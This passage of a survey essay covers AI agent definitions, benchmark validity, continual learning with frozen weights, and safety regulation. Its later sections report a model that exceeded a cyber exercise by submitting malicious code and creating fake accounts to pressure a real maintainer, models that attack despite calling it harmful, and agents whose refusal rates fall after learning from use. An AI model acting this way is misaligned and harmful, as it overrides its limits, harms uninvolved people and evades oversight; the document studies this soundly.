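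The missing definition does little harm if people read the scores narrowly. An airline that wants its bookings changed correctly can learn a lot from τ-bench without deciding what an agent is. The lack of a definition matters more when people treat a score as a measure of agency in general, because the abilities the benchmark tests then become the definition by default.

For example, τ-bench's measure of reliability leaves no room for learning. The measure, called pass^k, is the chance that a system succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c out of n attempts, the estimate is

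C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With three successes in four attempts, pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5. The answer is the same whether the one failure came first or last. But if a system with a notes file fails once and then succeeds three times, it may have learned from the failure. Yao and colleagues excluded methods in which a model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, because a real agent gets only one chance to serve a customer. This is reasonable for customer service, but the resulting measure suits a system that stays the same from one attempt to the next. (Benchmarks of continual learning have to measure exactly the change that pass^k assumes away.)

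Bent recommends that developers state which of her five dimensions their benchmark measures, but she doesn't ask them all to adopt her definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem with a compendium that links each proposed criterion for an agent to methods of testing it. Both approaches would help readers see that a high score for tool use, for instance, isn't evidence of learning.

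### Construct validity

Even with a clear definition, we would still need to know whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is said to measure. Zhu and colleagues split this into two questions for agent benchmarks. A benchmark has *task validity* if a system can solve its tasks if and only if the system has the ability being tested. It has *outcome validity* if a passing result means that the system solved the task.

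They examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. In τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. A program that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Most of the definitions discussed so far would not count the empty program as an agent.

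The fault is mainly in the choice of tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested τ-bench's scoring by altering a successful run, and the scoring correctly rejected both a wrong change to the database and a wrong answer to the customer. They found that an agent that did nothing passed only 5 of the 115 shopping tasks, so the problem is much smaller there.

Other benchmarks had faulty scoring. In SWE-bench Verified, where systems repair real software, some incorrect repairs pass the tests, and correcting for this would change 24% of the top 50 places in its ranking. A system could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests whether systems can write fast code for graphics processors, failed to enforce its own boundary between the agent and the correct answers, which were left in the processor's memory where the code under test could read them.

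Newer coding benchmarks have more varied tasks, but it is often still unclear what they measure. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) collected nine benchmarks from the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One provided too little information to analyse, and only two of the other eight explicitly stated the ability they were meant to measure. Berndt and colleagues had to infer it for the rest. Five of the eight used the share of tasks passed as their only main measure. Someone who reads such a score as "software engineering ability" assumes that repairing code to pass tests also reflects skill at understanding requirements, designing systems and reviewing other people's work. Berndt and colleagues emphasise that they identified possible threats to validity and haven't shown that any benchmark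 is invalid.

The simulated user is another source of error, and it is outside the agent wherever one draws the boundary. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment in which success rates on τ-bench's shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with tests with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

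Caban argues that such errors multiply. If a benchmark loses 30% of its validity through its tasks, 20% through its simulated users and 25% through its grading, at most

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42

of it remains. The percentages are invented for illustration, and Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, since nobody has a single scale on which to measure all three losses. The general point is still useful, because a careful grader cannot rescue a test with badly chosen tasks.

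### One harness for all, or scores for whole systems

One response to harness effects is to test every model in the same harness, as Liu and colleagues did with 27 models in AgentBench. They used one simple prompting method, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, because it was the cheapest and most common way to deploy such systems. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does the same for 191 long tasks, with one set of general-purpose tools that its designers checked was sufficient for every task. They aim to make differences between runs "attributable to model capability".

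A shared harness makes models easier to compare, but it may not be neutral. Yao and colleagues found that the strongest models did better with built-in tool calls than with actions written as text, and that adding a tool for "thinking" didn't help, perhaps because few models had been trained to use one. A harness that resembles a model's training will favour that model. Sometimes one harness doesn't work for every model. Llama 3 had no built-in format for tool calls in the τ-bench experiments, so its score in the main table comes from ReAct, while all the others come from tool-calling. Some of its low score may be due to the harness.

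The alternative is to score whole systems and let each developer choose the best harness for its model. These scores are the most relevant to customers, who use whole systems. This approach also credits good engineering, and it wouldn't penalise Llama for failing at clerical work that code can do. However, it makes it harder to tell why a system succeeded. ComtradeBench's script would rank just behind the leading models, which is fair if the aim is to collect trade records, but that ranking wouldn't help researchers learn what the models can do.

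The better remedy depends partly on where one locates agency. A standard harness suits views that locate it in the model, such as Butlin's, on which a language model is an agent because of how it learned. Whole-system scores better suit Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's graded view, because their profiles already include a system's tools and the setting it works in. Such scores also better suit the view that agency is a status, since people would hold a company answerable for its product rather than for the model inside it.

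The loop view is harder to place. Anthropic and LangChain both define an agent as a system that contains a model, which favours scoring whole systems. But they count the system as an agent because the model controls the next step, and a whole-system score doesn't show how much control the model had. Someone who holds this view would need both the score and a list of the decisions the harness makes.

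For most purposes, whole-system scores are the safer starting point. Even when every model runs in the same harness, the score reflects the model and harness together. Crediting the model alone assumes that the ranking would hold in a different harness. The τ-bench results give some reason to doubt this, though they are too few to settle it. Researchers can test the assumption by running every model in every harness. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues mention Harness-Bench, which does this for 48 model-harness combinations. This takes far more runs than a single ranking, but it can show whether a model leads in every harness or only in one that suits it.

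### How the boundary affects the five systems

All five example systems contain the same model, so they would share one entry in a ranking of models but have separate entries in a ranking of whole systems. Their scores in the ranking of systems could differ widely, even though the first four have identical weights.

The placement of the boundary matters least for the one-shot model because it has almost no harness. The fixed workflow's score is weak evidence about the model, since the program sets the order of the steps and when to submit a correction. Under a wide boundary, the workflow gets credit for those decisions, but it still isn't an agent on the loop view.

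A standard harness works best for the plain tool loop. The model makes most of the decisions in that loop, so replacing only the model is a fair way to compare models, at least if the harness doesn't favour one of them.

The boundary matters most for the tool loop with memory. Writing to the notes file changes the agent if the agent includes the harness, but changes only its environment if the agent is just the model. A standard harness that starts every test with an empty notes file would erase that change before measuring anything. The weight-updating agent does not have this problem, because its weights store what it learns and are part of the agent under either definition. A benchmark that tests a frozen copy would still miss whatever the agent learned after the copy was made.

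## Whether a system with frozen weights can learn continually

Of the five example systems, only the tool loop with memory is in dispute, because it keeps notes between sessions while its weights stay the same. Sutton denies that it learns, but this depends partly on the meaning of "learning", which no experiment can settle. How well notes work compared with weight updates is a factual question, and researchers began to test it in 2026.

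### The formal definition applied to a notes file

Under Abel and colleagues' definition, whether a system with frozen weights can learn continually depends on the choice of basis, the set of simpler "base agents" among which a continual learner never stops switching. They don't apply the definition to language-model agents, so the following is an extension of it.

Suppose that after a history h, the model in the tool loop sees the current session, c(h), and the notes, u(h), where u is the rule by which the system updates its notes file. If π is the frozen model, the probabilities of the system's next action are

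λ(h) = π(c(h), u(h)).

One possible basis takes a whole model together with its memory rule as a base agent. Each base agent starts with an empty file, updates the file by the rule u and acts on its contents. The tool loop with memory is one of these base agents. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent that belongs to a basis also reaches it, so this system has reached the basis before its first task. Under this basis, it is therefore not a continual learner, however useful its notes become.

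Another possible basis takes the model with one fixed version of the notes, m, as a base agent:

λ_m(h) = π(c(h), m).

After each history, the learning rule then selects the base agent whose notes match the current file, which reproduces the system's behaviour exactly. If the memory rule stops adding notes once the file is full, the system behaves like a single base agent from then on. If the rule instead deletes the oldest note to make room for a new one, the system may keep switching between base agents forever. Limiting the file's length doesn't prevent this, because the system could alternate between just two.

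The first choice of basis builds the memory rule into the base agents, but the training procedure could be built in too. A base agent would then be a network that trains on its own experience by a given procedure. The weight-updating agent would match one of these base agents from the start, so it, awkwardly, wouldn't be a continual learner either.

| What each base agent consists of | Tool loop with memory | Weight-updating agent |
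|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights and fixed notes | May be a continual learner | May be a continual learner |
| Fixed weights and a memory rule | Is not | May be |
| A training procedure and a memory rule | Is not | Is not |

Only the middle row gives Sutton's verdict, and it treats the two ways of storing experience differently. The definition allows this but doesn't justify it. Practical constraints don't settle the choice either, because they differ between developers. The company that trained a model can change both the weights and the notes, but a company that rents the model over the internet can change only the notes, so an agent with fixed notes is the renter's natural choice of base agent.

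The definition also leaves out whether the changes do any good. A system that filled its file with fresh nonsense every day might never settle on a base agent. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a definition that is looser about where learning happens and stricter about its purpose. It describes an update as

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e),

where θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness retains, and e for the experience. An agent may update the weights, the harness or both, so θ′ = θ is allowed. But the updates must aim to improve later performance while preserving useful earlier abilities. Whether harness updates achieve this is something one can measure.

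### Forgetting without changing a weight

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model was Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights, and the tasks came in blocks of 50. Each block contained one kind of task, and nobody told the agent when a block ended. After each block, the researchers tested the current harness on separate tasks of every kind in the stream. They compared three methods of changing the harness:

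- *ReasoningBank* turns each finished task into a short lesson, and retrieves the most similar lesson when a new task arrives.
- *GEPA* rewrites a section of strategy advice in the prompt, which the model reads on every task.
- *Meta-Harness* has a coding agent edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and even the harness's code. It keeps an edit only if accuracy improves on tasks like the current ones.

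There were four streams. In one, the topic changed as the agent moved between three databases. In another, the tools stayed the same but the correct way of working changed. A third moved from simulated science experiments to tool calls and then to a database, and the fourth combined all these changes. The original harness averaged 62.0%, and all three methods improved on it:

| Method | Final gain | Plasticity | Stability |
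|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +3.7 | +6.2 | −4.3 |
| ReasoningBank | +2.5 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Meta-Harness | +1.4 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the streams. Plasticity is the gain on a group of tasks by the end of its own block. Stability is the sum of the losses on a group while the agent learns from other groups, before and after that group's block.

The results only partly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that current methods trade stability for plasticity. GEPA has both the largest gains and the largest losses, but Meta-Harness does slightly worse than ReasoningBank on both measures, which a trade-off can't fully explain. The stability measure also includes every drop but no rises, so random variation alone would make it negative. Average losses of about two points are therefore weak evidence of forgetting.

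Some individual losses were much larger. In the stream where the way of working changed, the first block (BFCL-Miss) consisted of requests with missing details, and the agent had to ask the user for them. The second block (BFCL-Base) used the same tools, but the requests were complete and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. Under GEPA, accuracy on the incomplete requests went as follows:

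53.8 + 15.5 = 69.3% after their own block

69.3 − 13.0 = 56.3% after the next block

The lasting gain was 2.5 points, so more than four-fifths of the improvement disappeared. The agent also asked for clarification less often on incomplete requests, in 29.8% of test runs at the end of the first block but only 11.2% after the second. GEPA had replaced advice to ask with advice to act at once. A rule to ask only when something is missing would have suited both blocks.

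This is a case of *overwriting*. Another occurred in the combined stream. When a different kind of task arrived, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice, totaling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034 characters. Its 4.0-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared by the end. But text doesn't have to be overwritten. In the stream that moved between unrelated domains, GEPA added new sections and kept the old ones word for word, and the agent forgot nothing.

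*Interference* harms performance on tasks that the agent hasn't met yet. After two blocks of database work, GEPA's prompt included an instruction to explore the data before doing anything else. The model then looked things up when it should have asked the user, and its accuracy on incomplete requests fell 6.8 points below its accuracy with the original harness before any such request had appeared in the task sequence.

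ReasoningBank does not change the prompt, but it is prone to *retrieval collision*, in which two kinds of task look alike but need different treatment. The incomplete and complete requests were worded so similarly that a typical incomplete request matched a stored complete one as closely as it matched other incomplete ones, so a stricter similarity threshold would not have separated them. At the end of the stream, 52% of the incomplete requests retrieved a lesson from a complete one, and the gain had shrunk from 12.5 points to 4.5.

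These failures resemble catastrophic forgetting, but mixing old tasks with new ones, a common remedy for neural networks, didn't help GEPA. When Chen and colleagues randomly mixed the four groups of the combined stream, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because advice for all four groups still had to fit in one prompt.

A different remedy is to test each change on old tasks before accepting it. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, keep a set of earlier tasks, called anchors, that the system cannot consult while it works. They define historical loss as the number of anchors that the current harness solves but the proposed one fails. Suppose the current harness solves 15 of 20 anchors, and a new version solves 16 but fails two of the original 15. The new version's historical loss is 2, so a system with a historical-loss budget of 0 rejects it despite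 the higher total.

Kang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on six kinds of household task in a text-based world. With no limit on historical loss, the system's final success rate averaged 63.0%, and its forgetting averaged 10.9%. With the limit set to 0, the success rate was 61.7% and forgetting was 2.6%. A harness that never changed had a success rate of 47.1%. The check therefore prevented about three-quarters of the forgetting while lowering the success rate by about one percentage point, which suggests that much of the forgetting in such systems comes from careless updating rather than from the frozen weights.

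### How much experience helps

A strong model may do well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from it. To separate learning from ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every task. The normalised gain is

(reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

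A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

In one of the six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. The database has obscure conventions, such as storing the prices of electronics in cents and other prices in dollars. A system that learns these early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

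Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context, compared with 18.2% when it kept its own notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the whole history and 7.8% with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems, though one of these, Mem0, did just as well with GPT-5.4 (20.2%). Systems often kept early conclusions that feedback had shown to be wrong.

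Better methods can correct some of these beliefs. In an example from *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an agent sorts numbers into descending order and notes that larger numbers go first. The note misleads it when the next user wants ascending order. Most systems would add a second note and leave the first in place, where it could mislead the agent again. The paper's method, ReHarness, instead rewrites the old note to apply only to descending order. The revision may use only the record of the task that the note came from, so that answers from the new task don't leak into it.

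Xiao and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks from three benchmarks, including the one by Asawa and colleagues, with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. ReHarness had an average gain of 0.240, compared with 0.168 for the best alternative, which retrieved the five most similar past records without summarising them. On the tasks of Asawa and colleagues, it did only slightly better than keeping the whole history, and with Gemini it did no better. It improved most on a benchmark of travel planning, shopping, web search and formal reasoning. The results still show that a frozen model can get more out of the same experience when the harness manages that experience better.

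Such systems may perform worse with longer use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly condensed its notes. The notes helped at first, but with repeated condensing the system eventually performed worse than it would have with no memory. The harm grew with the amount written and did not come from any single bad note.

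The *Continual Learning Exam* uses tasks that are closer to ordinary work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a "ladder" of five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. In one ladder, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The agent must list the relevant bug fixes, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, check its security and write a notice for customers. Later assignments draw on findings from earlier ones. The agents' weights stay frozen, but their harnesses store what the agents learn and keep it through all 120 ladders.

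The benchmark's evaluation covered 17 combinations of model and harness. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.17% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. When it could revise a failed submission after feedback, it passed 47.67% and completed 28 of the 120 ladders. The harness made a large difference. With the same six models and one revision allowed, the Hermes-Agent harness averaged 28.17% and the OpenClaw harness averaged 16.75%.

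These scores say little about learning as such. With revision allowed, the median combination passed the first level of 62.5% of ladders and all five levels of 8.3%. A system that learned nothing and had the same 62.5% chance at every level would complete

0.625⁵ ≈ 9.5%

of the ladders, which is close to the observed figure. The levels also have longer checklists as they go up, so learning might be making up for greater difficulty, but the scores alone cannot show whether it is. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a matched comparison in which the harness returns to its initial state before every ladder. Until someone runs it, the exam measures how well agents handle connected work, and Asawa and colleagues' gain is the better measure of learning.

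### Notes compared with weight updates

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, another small open model. Two of them, including GEPA, change a prompt or a written playbook. The others change weights or compress long texts into a form the model can reuse. The clearest contrast is between two of the weight-based methods, SDFT and GRPO. The paper's version of self-distillation (SDFT) trains the model on new material while a penalty pulls it towards the answers its previous version would have given. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

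No method did best under every kind of change:

| What changes | What worked best | What went wrong with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves to unrelated tasks | Self-distillation | GEPA learned quickly and then forgot |
| Some facts change and others don't | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation damaged unchanged facts; prompts learned the new facts but lost others |
| A weak pattern drifts over several years | Self-distillation | Prompts and reinforcement learning got worse on later years |
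| The agent's own actions change its surroundings | A playbook and fine-tuning both helped | Success still fell as the sequence of steps grew |

The unrelated tasks were tool use, financial calculation and biology. GEPA's accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40% during training, but it lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks, presumably because keeping the model close to its former answers preserved its earlier skills.

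That pull is a handicap when the earlier answers are out of date. For the second kind of change, the researchers took facts from four monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested changed and unchanged facts separately. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 out of 1, because it could write them straight into the prompt. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved less on the changed facts, by 1.6 points on average, but it avoided this loss.

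For the third kind, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise in the following 30 days. Luck plays a large part in such outcomes, so GRPO can reward a bad prediction that happened to come true. GEPA wrote general advice about financial analysis that didn't help with later years. The self-distilled model's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, though few later years remained to test on by then.

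In the fourth setting, agents worked through linked steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training Qwen-8B on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate from 0 to 40.0%. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the models differed and only Qwen-8B learned from a stronger agent.

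*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. A comparison published four months later looks much better for context. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks in four environments: repairing a code library, managing files through apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. For memory, the system kept complete records of some of its earlier attempts in the context. For weight updates, it used GRPO on a small set of added weights. The researchers scored each task before the system could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. Average success rates with the best memory policy were:

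| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Weight updates | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Memory alone raised the average by 20.6 points, and weight updates alone raised it by 8.2. Adding weight updates to the best memory policy gained another 2.2 points, which could be chance given the variation between runs. But weight updates raised the average under all four memory policies, by as much as 6.3 points. One way of updating the weights, a self-distillation method, left the average slightly below that of the unchanged model when used alone.

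The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, all the tasks in a stream shared one environment, so a record of how the agent found something in one task was directly useful in later ones. The earlier study moved the model between unrelated tasks or changed the facts, and a shared prompt does the most harm under those conditions. Its prompt methods also condensed experience into advice, while Mirtaheri and colleagues kept complete records, the approach that had done best in Asawa and colleagues' tests.

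Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that memory and weight updates changed different behaviors. With memory alone, the model spent fewer steps looking up things it had already seen, but it also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the last database task of one stream, it submitted an answer without running any queries in all 16 attempts. When the system also updated its weights, it still spent fewer steps on repeated lookups, but it went back to checking its work more often.

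The best policy with frozen weights stored successful attempts until its memory was full, then stopped adding any. Relative to a basis of fixed notes, it eventually stops switching among them, so it is not a continual learner under the formal definition. A similar policy does qualify, because it discarded the oldest attempts to make room for new ones and could keep switching for as long as it kept succeeding. On streams of 21 to 44 tasks, it scored 47.9%, compared with 49.4% for the first policy. The difference between them would matter more on a longer stream whose tasks kept changing.

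*Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports a similar advantage for memory in a robot that has to reach a target with its hand. The researchers registered their main comparison in advance, which guards against choosing the most flattering result. In that comparison, a model that retrieved past experience had a success rate 23 points higher than one whose weights were trained on that experience. In another comparison, which they hadn't registered, giving a model access to retrieval without changing its weights raised its success rate by 34 points.

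### Poor learning or something else

Some researchers accept that notes help but deny that the system learns. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes a "frozen novice" problem, in which every session starts with the same weights, so better notes only produce a better-organised novice. The paper contrasts this with the brain, which gradually reorganises what it has stored into general knowledge. It argues formally that retrieving things the agent has met separately doesn't guarantee that the model can combine them in new ways, and that storing experience outside the weights doesn't change its skill at combining them. This argument applies only while the frozen system, with its notes, still gets some of those combinations wrong, so how much it matters depends on how capable the model already is.

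Other papers call the same process learning. *Memento-Skills* (2026) uses the term "deployment-time learning" for a frozen model that builds up a library of skills and revises them after feedback. *Learning on the Job* (2026) treats memory as the trainable part of a frozen agent. It also tests whether a memory built with one model helps another, which makes sense if the memory holds what the system has learned.

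The experiments on forgetting support the view that harness updates are a form of learning, though a poor one. Chen and colleagues measured every gain on tasks that the system had never seen, so it had acquired more than a list of old answers. Under GEPA, it picked up a general habit of asking for missing details, applied that habit to new requests and later lost it. These are ordinary signs of learning and forgetting. If harness updates only stored information, it would be hard to explain why lessons about databases made the system worse at handling incomplete requests.

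The limits of systems with frozen weights are a better reason to treat them as something other than continual learners than the word "novice" is. If no set of notes would enable a frozen model to perform a task, storing more experience as text won't help, whereas a weight update might. But notes are easier to correct than weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that systems can't easily edit, undo or delete knowledge once it is in the weights. A developer can restore an earlier version of a notes file, which also matters for safety.

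Much of the remaining disagreement comes from where people draw the agent's boundary. The model alone doesn't learn between sessions, but the model and harness together do, though often badly. Including the harness fits the evidence better, because Chen and colleagues and Asawa and colleagues both measured the performance of whole systems. It also avoids the lopsided basis that Sutton's verdict requires. But it doesn't show that notes can do everything weight updates can.

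The existing experiments are too limited to settle whether a system with frozen weights can learn continually as well as one whose weights are updated. The two broad comparisons that included weight updates mostly used models with eight or nine billion weights. The tests of leading commercial models left the weights frozen, partly because outsiders can't change them. A stronger model might make better use of its notes, or it might gain more from training, and nobody has compared the two at that scale. The task streams were also short. Chen and colleagues' longest had 200 tasks, which a coding assistant might handle in a few days. Over months, a context fills up, which should favour storing experience in weights, but repeated training also increases the risk that a network forgets what it learned earlier.

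*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes using both external notes and weight updates. An agent would first test and summarise its experience in the notes, then train only on patterns that had proved reliable many times. In the software example, the agent might keep this week's fault in the date tests as a note, and train on the rule for leap years only after it had worked in many projects.

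## How definitions of agency shape safety assessment and law

An agent that learns from its users can later behave quite differently from the version its developers tested before release. How much this matters to a safety assessor or legislator depends partly on how they define agency. Someone who equates agency with autonomy will want to limit how much control people give a system, while someone who sees it as a measurable property of a model may want to cap that property directly.

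### Limiting the control that people hand over

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define an AI agent as software that can make plans to suit its context in an environment that isn't fully predictable. They doubt that such software has agency in the philosophical sense, because philosophers usually explain actions by an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and AI systems are not known to have these. They therefore grade systems by who is in control:

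| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path to take | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to call, and with what arguments | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

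Mitchell and colleagues then examine how rising autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks exist at every level because the underlying model makes mistakes, but autonomy tends to amplify them. A model that calls one tool may pick the wrong one, while a multi-step agent may build on its error. If each step were right 95% of the time and nothing corrected the mistakes, a twenty-step task would succeed only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. An agent that observes its results can do better, as in the leap-year repair. Autonomy has mixed effects on other values. For example, more autonomous systems can help their users more, but they can also replace workers.

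Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety risks, because these include loss of life and lead to further harms. For example, an outsider who hijacks an agent might make it leak confidential information, then use that information to ruin someone's reputation or finances. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", since such systems could override human control. They think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

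Whether the recommendation applies to the tool loop depends on how one reads "constraints". The loop wrote new code for the leap-year rule and the tests ran it, so the loop is fully autonomous by the table's description. On one reading, if the loop can work only on a copy of the project, it stays within constraints set in advance, and the recommendation doesn't apply to it. On the stricter reading, Mitchell and colleagues would be opposing ordinary programming products such as Claude Code.

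The levels also don't account for how much damage the functions can do. A multi-step agent with a tool that installs heating software in hundreds of offices is more dangerous than a program that can write any code on a computer with no network connection, even though the program is one level higher. The argument supports keeping the constraints more strongly than it supports stopping models from writing code.

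### Measuring agency inside the model

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* argues that scoring agents by the tasks they complete, as benchmarks do, conflates agency with intelligence. It proposes measuring three other properties. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails.

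The method builds on work by Yida Chen and colleagues, who in 2024 used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For each dimension of agency, developers would train two probes on scenarios with several steps. One reads the current level from the model's activations, and the other supplies a direction, v, in which to push them:

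h → h + αv

Here h is the activations at a chosen layer, and α is the size of the push. While the model runs, a controller adjusts α until the reading matches a target between −1 and 1. An α of 1 shifts the reading by one standard deviation, so a given setting should mean the same thing in different models.

Regulators could use these "agency sliders" to require developers to test whether a system stays within its limits under adversarial conditions, and to set different limits for different industries. An agent that helps run critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, while a research assistant could have more independence. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher readings, and governments could set a ceiling that no developer may exceed, much as they limit emissions.

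All of this depends on sliders that are still untested. One difficulty, which Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments point to, is that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The proposal partly addresses this by choosing the layers where a push has the largest effect on behaviour. A harder problem is that the sliders act only on the model. If a developer gives the tool loop permission to install its own corrections, the system can do much more, but the readings may not change. A cap of this kind could therefore make a model less stubborn without limiting the damage that the whole system can cause.

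### Asking the model and running the loop

Asking a model to evaluate an action is a simpler way to assess it, but the answer may not predict what the same model does when it acts in a loop. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows why.

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model was deliberately given internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted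 malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had wrongly described the maintainer as part of the exercise. No real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They simulated the situation without internet access. In long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the model's context with a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

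After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after 16 it still attacked in every run. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. Even so, the comparison is a strong argument for testing the loop. Each model had the same weights when answering as when acting, but an assessor who relied on its answers would have missed the attacks.

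Reading the model's reasoning is not a complete remedy either, because only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5's reasons for treating its target as simulated were also often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI programming assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such files. A monitor that accepts this reasoning will let the attack through. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation.

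### Systems that become less safe in use

Running the loop before release tests the system as it is then. If the system learns from use after release, the assessment may soon be out of date.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested systems before and after changes to their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, a programming agent with frozen weights spent three rounds repairing software and wrote down strategies for itself. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. In the remaining 25%, it neither refused nor succeeded.

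A workflow can also become less safe. Shao and colleagues used an optimiser to rearrange the calls to an unchanged model so that it solved more programming problems, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the new arrangement, which looked harmless, the model answered each request three times and a further step selected the final answer. That step tended to select detailed answers, which for a harmful request could also be the more dangerous ones. On the loop view, such a system isn't an agent, but it would still need a new safety test.

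Safety declined gradually in models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. In a customer-service simulation, however, the safety of an agent with a growing memory stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. If tested every 50 rounds, this agent would have passed at round 50 and not been tested again until round 100.

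One might suspect that these agents had picked up bad habits from bad requests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ruled this out by letting seven models with frozen weights build up memories from harmless tasks only. They then gave the models harmful tasks and recorded how often the models carried them out. All seven became less safe on all three benchmarks. The results for four of them on web tasks and simulated household tasks were:

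| Model | Web, before | Web, after | Household, before | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
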